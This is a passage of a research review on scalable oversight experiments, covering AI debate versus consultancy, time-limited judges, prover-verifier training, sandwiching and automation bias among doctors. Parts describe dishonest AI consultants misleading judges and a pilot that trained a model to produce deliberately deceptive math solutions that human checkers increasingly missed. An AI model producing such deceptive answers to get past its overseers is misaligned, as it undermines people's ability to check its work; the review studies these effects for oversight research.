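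A second experiment, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), therefore added a rebuttal to each argument. It also gave judges more time, up to five minutes per judgment, and kept only the better half of 32 judges after a pilot. Judges could abstain. With the passage and quotations, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. When they also saw arguments and rebuttals, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. With a higher penalty for wrong answers, judges abstained more and were wrong about 13% of the time whether or not they saw the arguments. Seeing the arguments made no significant difference in any comparison, so a single written rebuttal was evidently not enough to make debate useful.

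Michael and colleagues then found a clear advantage for debate, but they changed several things at once. Their judges never saw the story, could question the debaters, and decided when to stop. The debaters were mostly members of a university debating team. Further sessions used GPT-4 in place of the human advisers.

| Advisers | Sessions | Average rounds | New quotation per round (characters, out of 500) | Judge accuracy |
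|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people debating | 154 | 2.7 | 362 | 84% |
| One human consultant | 96 | 4.0 | 402 | 74% |
| Two AI debaters | 87 | 3.8 | 127 | 78% |
| One AI consultant | 76 | 4.2 | 169 | 80% |

The comparison condition had also changed, which may explain much of the difference from the earlier null results. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help a judge who already has the quotations. Michael and colleagues asked whether two opposed advisers are better than one adviser who is wrong half the time. The answer could be no to the first question and yes to the second. Michael and colleagues had no condition with only the debaters' quotations, so their experiment can't show how much of the 84% came from the arguments.

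Quoting more did not by itself make judges more accurate. Human consultants quoted more per round than debaters, but their judges were less accurate. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer can leave out the passage that would settle the question, whereas an opponent has good reason to quote it. In human consultancies, 52% of judges' mistakes involved failing to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Dishonest human consultants persuaded judges to accept the wrong answer 40% of the time.

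The AI consultants were much worse at defending wrong answers. Judges accepted only 13% of their wrong answers but also rejected 26% of their correct ones, a response bias (c) of about +0.24 towards rejection. The AI debaters used evidence poorly, quoting about a third as much new text per round as human debaters, and 35% of what they quoted was repetition. Michael and colleagues take these results as a sign that debate improves, and consultancy gets worse, as advisers become more skilled. The evidence for this trend is weak, though, because the AI results did not differ significantly from either of the human ones. The group of participants also changed over time, and debates began in February 2023, consultancy in June and the AI sessions in July. Michael and colleagues partly controlled for this.

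Khan and colleagues tested the idea with stronger AI debaters. They used GPT-4-Turbo to write 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. A tool checked every quotation against the story and marked it as verified or unverified, and the researchers told judges to trust only verified ones. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Michael and colleagues found a similar figure for consultancy with AI consultants, 80%, so the improvement between the two studies was almost entirely in debate.

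Selecting for persuasiveness is a plausible reason. In a tournament with language-model judges, debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer than for the wrong one, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. But the two studies also differed in other ways. Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds at three, trained their judges, and dropped those who performed poorly.

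Kenton and colleagues tested debate on tasks with and without a hidden text, using language models as judges. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate without a hidden text did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly, and it could make the judge less accurate when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. If the same holds for human judges, some of the gains on QuALITY come from the hidden text and would be smaller or absent on tasks without one.

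### Debate with nothing hidden

Carro and colleagues ran the most recent test with people and did not hide any text from the judges. Their five experiments involved 507 laypeople, and Claude Opus 4.5 did the arguing. Each judge chose between two statements and gave a confidence rating, before and after reading a debate or questioning a consultant. One pair of statements concerned American policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it funded research into them and concluded they were not viable. The debater on the true side pointed to Concorde, which entered service in 1976. The other argued that research had failed to produce an aircraft that could reliably fly at such speeds.

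Accuracy rose significantly after debate, from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), and fell slightly after consultancy, from 51.25% to 48.75%, which was not significant. But these tests compare each group with its own starting point. A simple test comparing the two groups' final accuracy (53 of 92 right after debate, 39 of 80 after consultancy) gives a p-value of about 0.25, so the final verdicts alone do not establish that debate was better than consultancy.

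The gain from debate looks larger than it probably is because the groups had unequal starting points. People who began with a false general belief initially chose the right statement 20% of the time in the debate group and 37.5% of the time in the consultancy group, so the debate group had more mistakes to correct. Two further groups in the same study read debates of the same kind and gave a verdict before discussing it with anyone. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group (127 people) and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other (105 people). Across all three debate groups (324 people), it rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, so a gain of about 10 points is a better estimate than 16. This gain is very unlikely to be chance, because 58 people changed from wrong to right and only 25 from right to wrong. But a direct comparison with consultancy remains inconclusive (p is about 0.11), mainly because the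 consultancy group is small.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues compared the two formats in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who judged whether specific claims about the disease were true. GPT-4o argued from reference sources that it cited, and judges could question it over three rounds. The study recorded 448 sessions in each format. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The difference in final accuracy was significant (p < 0.01), although the same 68 people supplied all the sessions.

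Debate helped both belief groups about equally, raising accuracy by 6.9 points among people with mainstream views and 7.0 among sceptics. Consultancy lowered accuracy by 7.5 points among people with mainstream views but raised it by 5.0 among sceptics. The two groups had similar accuracy before debate (64.2% and 62.0%), so the general beliefs that Rahman and colleagues recruited for made little difference to how well people judged the specific claims. The study is therefore only a mild test of whether debate can overcome prejudice.

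Published percentages from both studies make it possible to work out who changed their minds.

| Group | Right at first, wrong at the end | Wrong at first, right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate (all three groups) | 25 of 157 (16%) | 58 of 167 (35%) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream views, debate | 20 of 149 (13%) | 36 of 83 (43%) |
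| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream views, consultancy | 52 of 144 (36%) | 35 of 83 (42%) |

Debate corrected mistaken judges about as often as consultancy did. Debate did better overall because judges who were right at first mostly stayed right. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer talked many judges out of a correct view, which is harder to do against an opponent. The size of debate's lead therefore depends on how often the consultant is wrong, which both studies set at half the time. Consultancy also made judges more confident without making them more accurate. In the study by Carro and colleagues, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 after consultancy.

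### What a hidden text does to a comparison of formats

When the text is hidden from judges, their own knowledge can explain little of the result. In 91% of the debates run by Michael and colleagues, judges began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. When such a judge reaches the right verdict, the information almost certainly came from the advisers. Experiments on real-world claims can't assume that judges start with so little knowledge. The judges in Rahman and colleagues' study were right more than 60% of the time before any AI had written anything, and Carro and colleagues had to balance true and false beliefs in advance.

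Even on QuALITY, judges sometimes start out better than chance. Khan and colleagues' judges were right 60% of the time in the answer-only condition, perhaps because some of the wrong answers sound slightly wrong even to someone who hasn't read the story. Using 50% as the baseline would overstate a format's benefit by 10 percentage points.

The design also favors formats with quotations. A judge who can't open the story can't check a bare answer. A chain of reasoning is little better, because its premises are facts about the story that the judge has to take on trust. Verified quotations are the only part of the answer that the judge knows to be true. In an ordinary document search, the user can often open the document, so a format that gives the passage's location may work as well as one that prints the passage. Parrish and colleagues' 90-second condition is closer to an ordinary search, and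 there too the quotations accounted for the improvement.

Quotations can be accurate and still mislead. In the alien ship question, the writers on both sides quoted the ship's machine saying that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. One writer used the line as evidence that the masters want the passengers unharmed, and the other as a hint that the masters are bounty hunters. The strongest point against the bounty hunter reading is that the story never mentions them, but no quotation can prove that something is absent. Parrish and colleagues' judges could look for the word in the passage. A judge in a fully hidden design would have to trust one debater's claim that it is absent, or treat the other's failure to produce a counterexample as evidence. Debate has an advantage here over a single answer with quotations, because a second debater has read the rest of the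 story.

The number of quotations can also influence judges. In the first of Parrish and colleagues' experiments, each extra quotation made judges about 4 points more likely to choose the answer it supported with arguments present, and about 3 points more likely without them. An experimenter who compares a format that has three quotations to one that has a single quotation may be measuring this effect.

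### When the judge has the facts but lacks the skill

In the paint problem, the judge has all the facts, and quoting them doesn't expose the wrong division. A debater could expose it by pointing out that three gallons cover 1,200 square feet, which most adults can confirm. Debate should work for problems like this, where checking the disputed step is easier than producing the whole solution.

It is less clear what happens when the judge can't check the disputed step either. Two debaters might disagree over whether a lemma in a proof holds, and a judge who doesn't know the mathematics would have nothing like a verified quotation to rely on. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a limited kind of expertise gap, in which the debaters have privileged access to a text, and that it is unclear how their result would extend to differences in reasoning skill. They also note that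 some questions may lead both sides to arguments too complex for the judge to follow, and the debate would then end in stalemate.

None of the human experiments described here tested this case. Parrish and colleagues' judges had access to all the facts but lacked the time to find them. The judges in the other studies lacked facts about a story, a technology or a disease. Carro and colleagues hid no document, but they say their questions were hard because of specialist content and did not require many steps of reasoning. Their debaters could help simply by telling the judge about Concorde.

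The available evidence on skill comes from language-model judges and is mixed. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found little or no benefit from debate on coding and logic tasks when the model criticising an answer had no advantage over the judge. Carro and colleagues' own language-model judges probably knew most of the relevant facts from their training, and debate had no consistent effect on them. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks.

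A human experiment could test this suggestion by showing the same answers in two formats, with half of the judges able to read the source for as long as they want and half unable to see it. If a format is better only for the judges who can't see the source, its advantage comes from delivering evidence, and there is no reason to expect the same advantage on a proof. A separate test of skill would need problems that judges get wrong even when they have every fact and as much time as they want. The experimenter would first have to confirm this with an answer-only group, then test whether debate or any other format makes judges more accurate than that group.

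## Time limits on judges

Experimenters can also weaken judges by limiting their time. A person with 45 seconds to check a solution can't verify every line and has to decide from what they manage to read, as a future supervisor might with the work of an AI system. The method is cheap because ordinary adults can judge ordinary problems. Experimenters can also loosen or remove the limit and see what changes.

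### Altered images and skimmed stories

Carefully chosen changes to a photograph's pixels can make object-recognition programs badly misidentify what it shows. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether such changes also fool people. They altered photographs so that ten programs would take a cat for a dog, for example, or a spider for a snake. They showed 38 people each photograph for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and the viewers chose between the two options. Viewers made more mistakes on the altered photographs than on the originals. They also made more mistakes on them than on photographs with the same alteration added upside down, so poorer image quality can't be the whole explanation.

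Elsayed and colleagues limited the time partly because people who can study a clear photograph rarely misidentify it, so a small effect would not show. Experiments on AI answers need a time limit for the same reason if the problems are easy. Elsayed and colleagues also believed that a very brief view leaves the brain little time for feedback between its visual areas, so that it works more like computer vision programs. That argument is about vision and gives no reason to think that someone reading arithmetic in a hurry resembles a weaker reasoner.

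The alterations generally did not fool people who had no time limit. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that these people may be harder to fool in general, or just as easy to fool with other alterations that a method based on these programs doesn't find. The same uncertainty applies to experiments on AI answers. Even if judges with plenty of time catch the errors that fooled hurried ones, an AI that had learned to deceive unhurried judges might still get other errors past them.

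*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) used a time limit to pick out the hard questions that the debate experiments later drew on. A reader saw a question and its possible answers, then pressed a button to reveal the story. The reader had 40 seconds to skim it or search for keywords, and 5 more to answer after it disappeared. Five people tried each question under this limit, and it went into the hard set if most of them got it wrong. The hard set contained 3,360 of the 6,737 questions. Without a time limit, readers got 89.1% of a sample of the hard questions right.

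The gap between timed and untimed readers partly results from how Pang and colleagues chose the hard questions. A question could be in the hard set only if at most two of five timed readers answered it correctly, so timed readers had to score below 50% on the set. Some questions qualified by chance. If every question were equally difficult and each timed reader had a 60% chance of answering it correctly, a majority would still get about 32% of the questions wrong. The untimed readers' 89.1% is also the score of a majority vote among three readers, and individuals would probably score lower.

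The pay records allow a fairer comparison because they cover both hard and easy questions. Timed readers earned 20 cents for each right answer and averaged $1.03 for every ten questions, one of which was an attention check, so they were right about half the time. The majority vote of untimed readers was right 93.5% of the time. A 45-second limit clearly makes people much worse at reading comprehension, even when the comparison isn't limited to hard questions.

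### Solutions to check in 45 seconds

Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write solutions that a much smaller model could check, then tested whether people could also check them under a time limit. They drew solutions to grade-school problems from this model after each round of training and, for comparison, from the model before training and from two stages of a version trained only to get the right answer. They sampled up to one correct and one wrong solution per problem from each source. They left out problems for which they had only one kind; in each round, about a third of the problems produced 128 solutions that were all correct or all wrong.

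The team randomly assigned solutions to its 75 contractors, with each contractor seeing equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from every source. It told them that they might not have time to read everything and that this was intentional. Each person worked for at most four hours, to limit learning and fatigue, and was paid for completing the task regardless of accuracy. The team excluded four people, whose verdicts were no better than chance.

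Contractors could reliably tell correct from wrong solutions written before training. They were slower and less accurate with solutions from the model trained only for correctness, especially on problems the model could not reliably solve. OpenAI reported in its announcement, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), that evaluators with limited time made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones.

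During training, these solutions first became longer, because the model solved each problem by several methods, and later became largely unintelligible. More time would probably not help a judge with an unintelligible solution, but it might help with one that gives several methods, since the judge could compare the results. Kirchner and colleagues had no untimed condition, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

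Contractors checked the solutions trained to be checkable more accurately and faster from one round to the next. By the end, they checked these solutions about as well as those from before training, and the model solved many more problems. So the training preserved checkability but did not improve it. However, the model gained only about half as much accuracy as the one trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee propose to avoid this loss of accuracy by training one model to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form.

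Kirchner and colleagues report the average time contractors took to label a solution, counting only correct labels, and contractors had at most 45 seconds per solution. If contractors made the most mistakes on the hardest solutions, those solutions are underrepresented in the average. The slowdown on solutions from the model trained only for correctness may therefore be larger than reported.

None of these solutions came from a model trained to deceive. The only results from human judges on deliberately deceptive solutions come from an earlier pilot. The team produced those solutions by rewarding the model for wrong answers that convinced the smaller model.

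| | Main experiment | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 75, four of whom the team excluded | 10 |
| Time limit | 45 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Solutions | From models trained to be checkable, trained only for correctness, or not yet trained | Mainly deceptive solutions, and solutions from a model rewarded only for convincing the smaller model |
| Assignment | Random, with correct and wrong solutions balanced | Earlier training rounds first, over a month |
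| Main finding | Training for correctness alone made solutions harder to check; training for checkability did not | Judges caught fewer deceptive solutions from later rounds |

Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed because learning or fatigue may have affected the results. Practice would have helped judges catch more errors in later rounds, so the real decline would be larger than the one observed. Fatigue or boredom would have made them catch fewer, which could have produced the decline even if the solutions were equally deceptive throughout. Judges might also have become more willing to accept solutions over the month, which would look the same as fatigue in the results.

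The solutions plausibly did become more deceptive. Early ones often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones tended to have a single flaw in otherwise sound reasoning, as the paint solution does. But the paper's abstract reports the decline in human accuracy without mentioning the problem with the pilot, and ten people judging the rounds in a fixed order are weak evidence of a decline. The pilot also found no significant change in judges' accuracy over three rounds of rewarding a model only for convincing the smaller one, but it had too few judges to rule out a moderate change.

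### How a deadline changes the ranking of formats

Under a deadline, judges may never reach the mistake in a long answer. The model's original paint solution is about 250 words long, and the problem adds another 80. The wrong division comes about 200 words from the start. Someone who reads 240 words a minute gets through 180 words in 45 seconds, so they would have to guess just before reaching the mistake. In the same time, they could check each of the shortened steps shown earlier, which take one line. With 90 seconds, they could finish the long version too. Real judges skim and jump to the sums, but a comparison of these two versions at 45 seconds would still partly measure their length.

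Psychologists describe this with a *speed–accuracy curve*, which shows how well people perform at each amount of time allowed. One common form is:

d′(t) = λ (1 − e^(−(t − δ)/τ)), for t greater than δ

Here t is the time allowed, δ is the time before the judge learns anything useful, τ sets how slowly d′ rises after that, and λ is the level d′ would reach with unlimited time.

Suppose short steps have λ = 1.5, δ = 5 seconds and τ = 15 seconds. Detailed explanations take longer to absorb but give the judge more information, so they have λ = 2.5, δ = 15 seconds and τ = 40 seconds.

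| Time allowed | d′ with short steps | d′ with detailed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 45 seconds | 1.40 | 1.32 |
| 90 seconds | 1.49 | 2.12 |

An experimenter who allowed 20 seconds would conclude that short steps are much better. One who allowed 45 seconds would find the formats about equally good, and one who allowed 90 seconds would conclude that short steps are much worse. All three would have measured correctly, but none could tell from a single time limit that the ranking depends on the time allowed.

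A deadline can also make judges more or less likely to accept answers. Judges who run out of time still have to give a verdict, and they may base it on how fluent or well organized the text looks. Suppose judges run out of time on half of the solutions in one format and accept 80% of those, right or wrong. These guesses alone would make them accept 40% of all the wrong solutions. Overall accuracy would not reveal this bias, because in a sample with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, guesses are right half the time whichever way judges lean.

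### Time pressure in AI-assisted decisions

Experiments show that time pressure can create a difference between two ways of presenting the same AI advice. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023), participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying logical rules to their symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time, always with a short explanation. Some participants saw the recommendation with the puzzle, while others saw it only after giving their own answer, which they could then change.

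In the second experiment, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes. Some saw two timers, one counting down the time left in the session and one showing a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle. Scores in the table give half credit for an inferior medicine. "Followed poor advice" is the share of the AI's inferior or wrong recommendations that people adopted.

| | Score, no timers | Score, timers | Seconds per puzzle, no timers | Seconds per puzzle, timers | Followed poor advice, no timers | Followed poor advice, timers |
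|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| AI shown first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| AI shown after own answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

Without timers, the timing of the AI's recommendation made no significant difference. With timers, people who saw it first were 14 seconds faster per puzzle and followed poor advice significantly more often. The two groups had almost the same scores both with and without timers, so scores alone would not have revealed this difference. Time pressure lowered scores by 3 points for people with the AI's help and by 15 points for people without it.

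The advantage of seeing the AI's recommendation first, compared with having no AI, grew from 11 points to 23. The group without AI was small, so the exact increase is uncertain, but the same thing could easily happen in a study of output formats. Judges who see only the answer must work everything out themselves, and a deadline hurts them most. Any format that does some of that work may then look more useful than it would to judges with more time.

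Time pressure doesn't always make people accept more AI answers. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separately varied the time for looking at the problem and the time for the final decision. The effect of looking time depended on the task. People were more likely to follow the AI's suggestion when they had *longer* for the final decision, and they generally kept their first answers. This may be because hurried people stay with whichever answer they have first, the AI's or their own. If so, a deadline would raise false acceptance when the judge sees the AI's answer first, and false rejection when the judge attempts the problem first. The results of Swaroop and colleagues fit only the first prediction. When the AI's answer came second, people under time pressure followed poor advice slightly more often,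 although the timers hurried both stages.

### Designs that show the effect of time

The most direct way to test whether a ranking of formats depends on the deadline is to assign several deadlines at random. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, gave people either 4 or 15 seconds to respond to a scenario, with and without AI assistance. Two deadlines can show that a format's effect changes with time, but estimating a curve takes at least three or four. One should be long enough that more time no longer helps, because otherwise the experimenter can't tell a format that is slow to read from one that never becomes clear.

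Experimenters also have to decide whether each person gets one deadline or several. In the first experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, alternating between blocks with and without timers. After a block with timers, people kept working quickly even without them. When the AI's recommendation came first, people did not follow poor advice significantly more often under time pressure (p = 0.13). The rise was clear in the second experiment, in which each person worked with timers throughout or not at all. Giving each judge one deadline avoids this carryover, but it takes more judges because people differ a great deal in skill and speed.

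Whether judges know the limit in advance also matters, because those who do can plan, for example by skipping to the calculations. This resembles ordinary work under a deadline. To measure how much a judge has learned from a format by a certain moment, an experimenter can instead interrupt at unpredictable times and ask for an immediate verdict.

Experimenters can also let judges take as long as they like and measure time as a separate outcome. Swaroop and colleagues plot accuracy against time, and one form of assistance is clearly better than another only if it is faster and at least as accurate. Otherwise the choice depends on how much time and mistakes matter. At the rates in the table, a person with timers who saw the AI's recommendation first would complete about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and follow about seven poor recommendations. A person who saw it after answering would complete about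 22 and follow about four. Showing the recommendation first would therefore look better on puzzles solved per hour but worse on mistakes that got through.

Instead of a time limit, Michael and colleagues gave judges a small penalty for each extra round of debate, to represent a non-expert's limited time and attention. Debates were 68% as long as consultancies, and judges were more accurate in them. But judges didn't always use their time well. In a third of the debates that they got wrong, they had stopped after a single round, or immediately after changing their minds, before the debaters could respond.

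### Whether lack of time resembles lack of knowledge

More time helps a hurried judge find errors, but it may not help a judge who lacks the knowledge to recognize them. Someone who can divide will see the mistake in the paint solution if they spend a few seconds on the right line, so they only need enough time to find that line. A novice may quickly find the doubtful step in a proof and still be unable to tell, after an hour, whether it is valid.

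A hurried expert and a novice may need different formats. The expert benefits from a short answer, or from a marker on the step most likely to be wrong. The novice may need definitions and smaller steps, which make the answer longer, and under a deadline the extra length could hurt more than the explanations help. An experiment with hurried judges could therefore favour a format that is worse for the people it is supposed to represent.

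There is some evidence that the same formats help judges who lack ability and judges who lack time. The small model that Kirchner and colleagues used for training lacked ability, and solutions written to suit it also became easier for hurried contractors to check. Clearly ordered steps may help both. But the test covered only grade-school mathematics, which most adults can do, so the contractors were mainly short of time. The result doesn't show that the same training would help people check mathematics they don't understand. Testing whether the same formats work best for both groups would require comparing capable judges under a deadline with less capable judges who have no deadline.

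Some judges, such as pathologists, often work under time pressure. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) had pathology specialists estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI assistance, and put them under time stress for half of the estimates. An experimenter choosing a format for such people can set the limit to match the time they have at work, without assuming anything about how weaker judges would behave.

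## Expert and novice judges

Suppose an AI tells an adult to take 4 grams of paracetamol four times a day. A pharmacist can reject this immediately, because 4 grams is the usual maximum for a whole day. A layperson who sees only the answer has to guess. If the AI also quotes the daily maximum from the packet, the layperson can reject the answer too, but the pharmacist learns nothing new. If the AI explains at length how the liver processes the drug, the pharmacist may find the mistake behind the wrong dose, but the layperson may be persuaded to accept the dose.

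A judge can be an expert in one of several ways without being an expert in the others. *Subject expertise* is knowledge of the topic. *Practice at judging* is experience of checking answers, which teaches people where an AI tends to go wrong. *General ability* covers skills such as fast reading and sound reasoning, which help with almost any question. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers on assertions, which are statements about what a piece of code should always do. The programmers knew the language but judged the AI's assertions badly, and plain-English explanations did not help overall.

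### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed *sandwiching* in 2021 as a design for scalable oversight research. Experimenters choose a task at which a model does better than typical people but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable results from the model without help from experts, and the experts then check those results. For example, laypeople might try to get sound medical advice from a language model, and doctors would then grade the advice.

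Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, were the first to try this, in a simplified form. Participants could not retrain the model, and answer keys replaced live experts. Five people answered 100 exam questions from MMLU, and five others answered 100 questions from QuALITY with five minutes for each, too little to read the whole story. Both groups could ask the model anything and saw the right answer after each question. They then answered another 100 questions without the model.

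| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 chains of thought | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted majority vote of people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The expert figures are rough. The 90% for MMLU is the test creators' guess at how a committee of experts would score. The 93.5% for QuALITY is the accuracy of the majority vote among Pang and colleagues' untimed readers, so an "expert" on that task is someone who has read the story.

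These results also leave out two of the ten participants. Without the model, one scored 84% on MMLU, against an average of 57% for the other four, and one scored 89% on QuALITY, against 49%. Bowman and colleagues could not fully rule out cheating but thought the first was unusually good at trivia and the second at speed-reading. There was a reason to exclude them, since sandwiching needs participants who know less than the model, but the team acknowledges that this also makes it harder to see cases in which the model doesn't help.

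With practice, the remaining participants learned to trust the model on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. This seems to have helped their scores little, since their accuracy with the model rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the task. They were also often sure of wrong answers. On MMLU, the group vote reached the highest possible confidence on 84 questions, and about 16 of those answers were wrong.

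### People who already knew the answer

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed these data in *Confirmation bias*. On MMLU, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong (p = 0.013). A second dataset from the same team had the same pattern (3.6 and 5.8). On QuALITY, the number of messages made no difference. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the gain on MMLU may have come from people answering the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model.

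By a rough calculation, this strategy could explain the whole gain. Suppose people working alone know some answers and guess among the four options on the rest. Their accuracy of 57.2% then means they know about 43% of the answers. If they defer to the model on the other 57%, and the model gets 57.2% of those right, their accuracy is 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%. Bowman and colleagues observed 75.4%. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, somewhat below the observed 76.8%. The extra gain may have come from checking, since participants on that task asked the model for quotations and searched the story for words it mentioned.

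The calculation assumes, not quite accurately, that people know exactly which answers they know and that the model does equally well on the questions they don't know. The message counts are also weak evidence of deference. Hard questions take longer to discuss and lead to more mistakes, so long conversations would be correlated with mistakes even if every message helped. People also sent more than four messages on average even when they were right, which is more than simple deference requires.

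The strategy's benefit shrinks as models improve, which matters for scalable oversight. It would add about 18 points to the accuracy of the model in this experiment, but the same people would add only about 4 points to a model that is right 90% of the time. Recchia and colleagues' own experiments, which used questions that most laypeople would find difficult, found no overall advantage for the oversight methods they tried. Anyone comparing formats should therefore report results separately for questions that judges could not answer unaided.

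### Wrong advice and medical experience

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Beside each mammogram, they saw a rating that they believed came from an AI. These ratings were correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy with a correct suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
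|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With correct suggestions, the groups' accuracy differed by less than 3 points, so an experiment without wrong suggestions would have missed almost all of the benefit of experience. With wrong suggestions, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but were still wrong more than half the time. Inexperienced radiologists were also significantly more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that overstated the danger.

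These figures do not show how the radiologists would have rated the same mammograms alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the AI was simulated, so the results concern how doctors respond to advice they believe comes from an AI.

A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include readings without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on brain scans. On scans where the AI wrongly reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 cases "unremarkable" when working alone, but only 7 of 30 with the AI. The count fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced ones. Each group had only about three readers. The very experienced readers' result on these scans also doesn't prove that they could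 tell good advice from bad, because someone who ignored the AI completely would have shown no change either.

Experience protected doctors less in a much larger experiment. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have less training in doing so. Each doctor diagnosed eight X-rays with written advice, which was accurate in six cases and inaccurate in two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. The label did not significantly affect diagnoses. In the two cases with inaccurate advice, 28% of the radiologists got both diagnoses right and 28% got both wrong, compared with 17% and 42% of the other physicians.

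These shares imply that radiologists were right about 50% of the time with inaccurate advice and the other physicians about 38%. With accurate advice, accuracy was about 40 points higher for radiologists and 38 points higher for the others. Radiologists were better at the task, but their accuracy depended just as much on whether the advice was accurate. The sample leaned towards less experienced doctors, which may be why expertise protected them so much less than in the mammogram study.

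Gaube and colleagues conclude that individual doctors vary widely in how easily bad advice misleads them. The evidence for this is weak because each doctor saw only two cases with inaccurate advice. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of misdiagnosing each of these cases, 25% would get both wrong and 25% would get both right, which is close to the actual result.

Experts may also notice an error without acting on it. The radiologists rated the quality of inaccurate advice 1.00 point lower than that of accurate advice, compared with 0.40 points among the other physicians, but inaccurate advice harmed the radiologists' diagnoses as much as the other physicians'. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, and some of those ratings contained planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, which corresponds to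 a d′ of about 1.1 and a clear leaning towards acceptance (c of about −0.7). They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. Yet they rarely revised their own ratings after seeing the AI's. A format may therefore seem more useful in a study that scores experts' opinions of an answer than in one that scores what they do next.

### Easy and hard decisions

A judge can be an expert on one question and a novice on the next. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared easy and hard decisions. In the study, 200 participants read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options, with an AI's prediction on the screen. About half also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the AI.

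To measure difficulty, the team first had the participants classify some of the biographies without the AI. If a is the share of people who chose the most popular answer for a biography, its difficulty is:

d = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

The formula gives 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when people spread evenly over the five options. If 90% agree, it gives 0.125. It measures agreement, not correctness, so a biography that nearly everyone gets wrong in the same way counts as easy.

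Zhang and colleagues analysed 14 biographies that the AI had got wrong. People accepted more of the wrong predictions as difficulty rose. Highlighting the words the AI relied on made people accept fewer on the easy biographies, but this benefit disappeared as the decisions became harder, and highlighting may have increased acceptance on the hardest. Someone who already knows that a biography describes a surgeon can see that the AI relied on the wrong words, but someone who is unsure has nothing to compare the highlighted words with.

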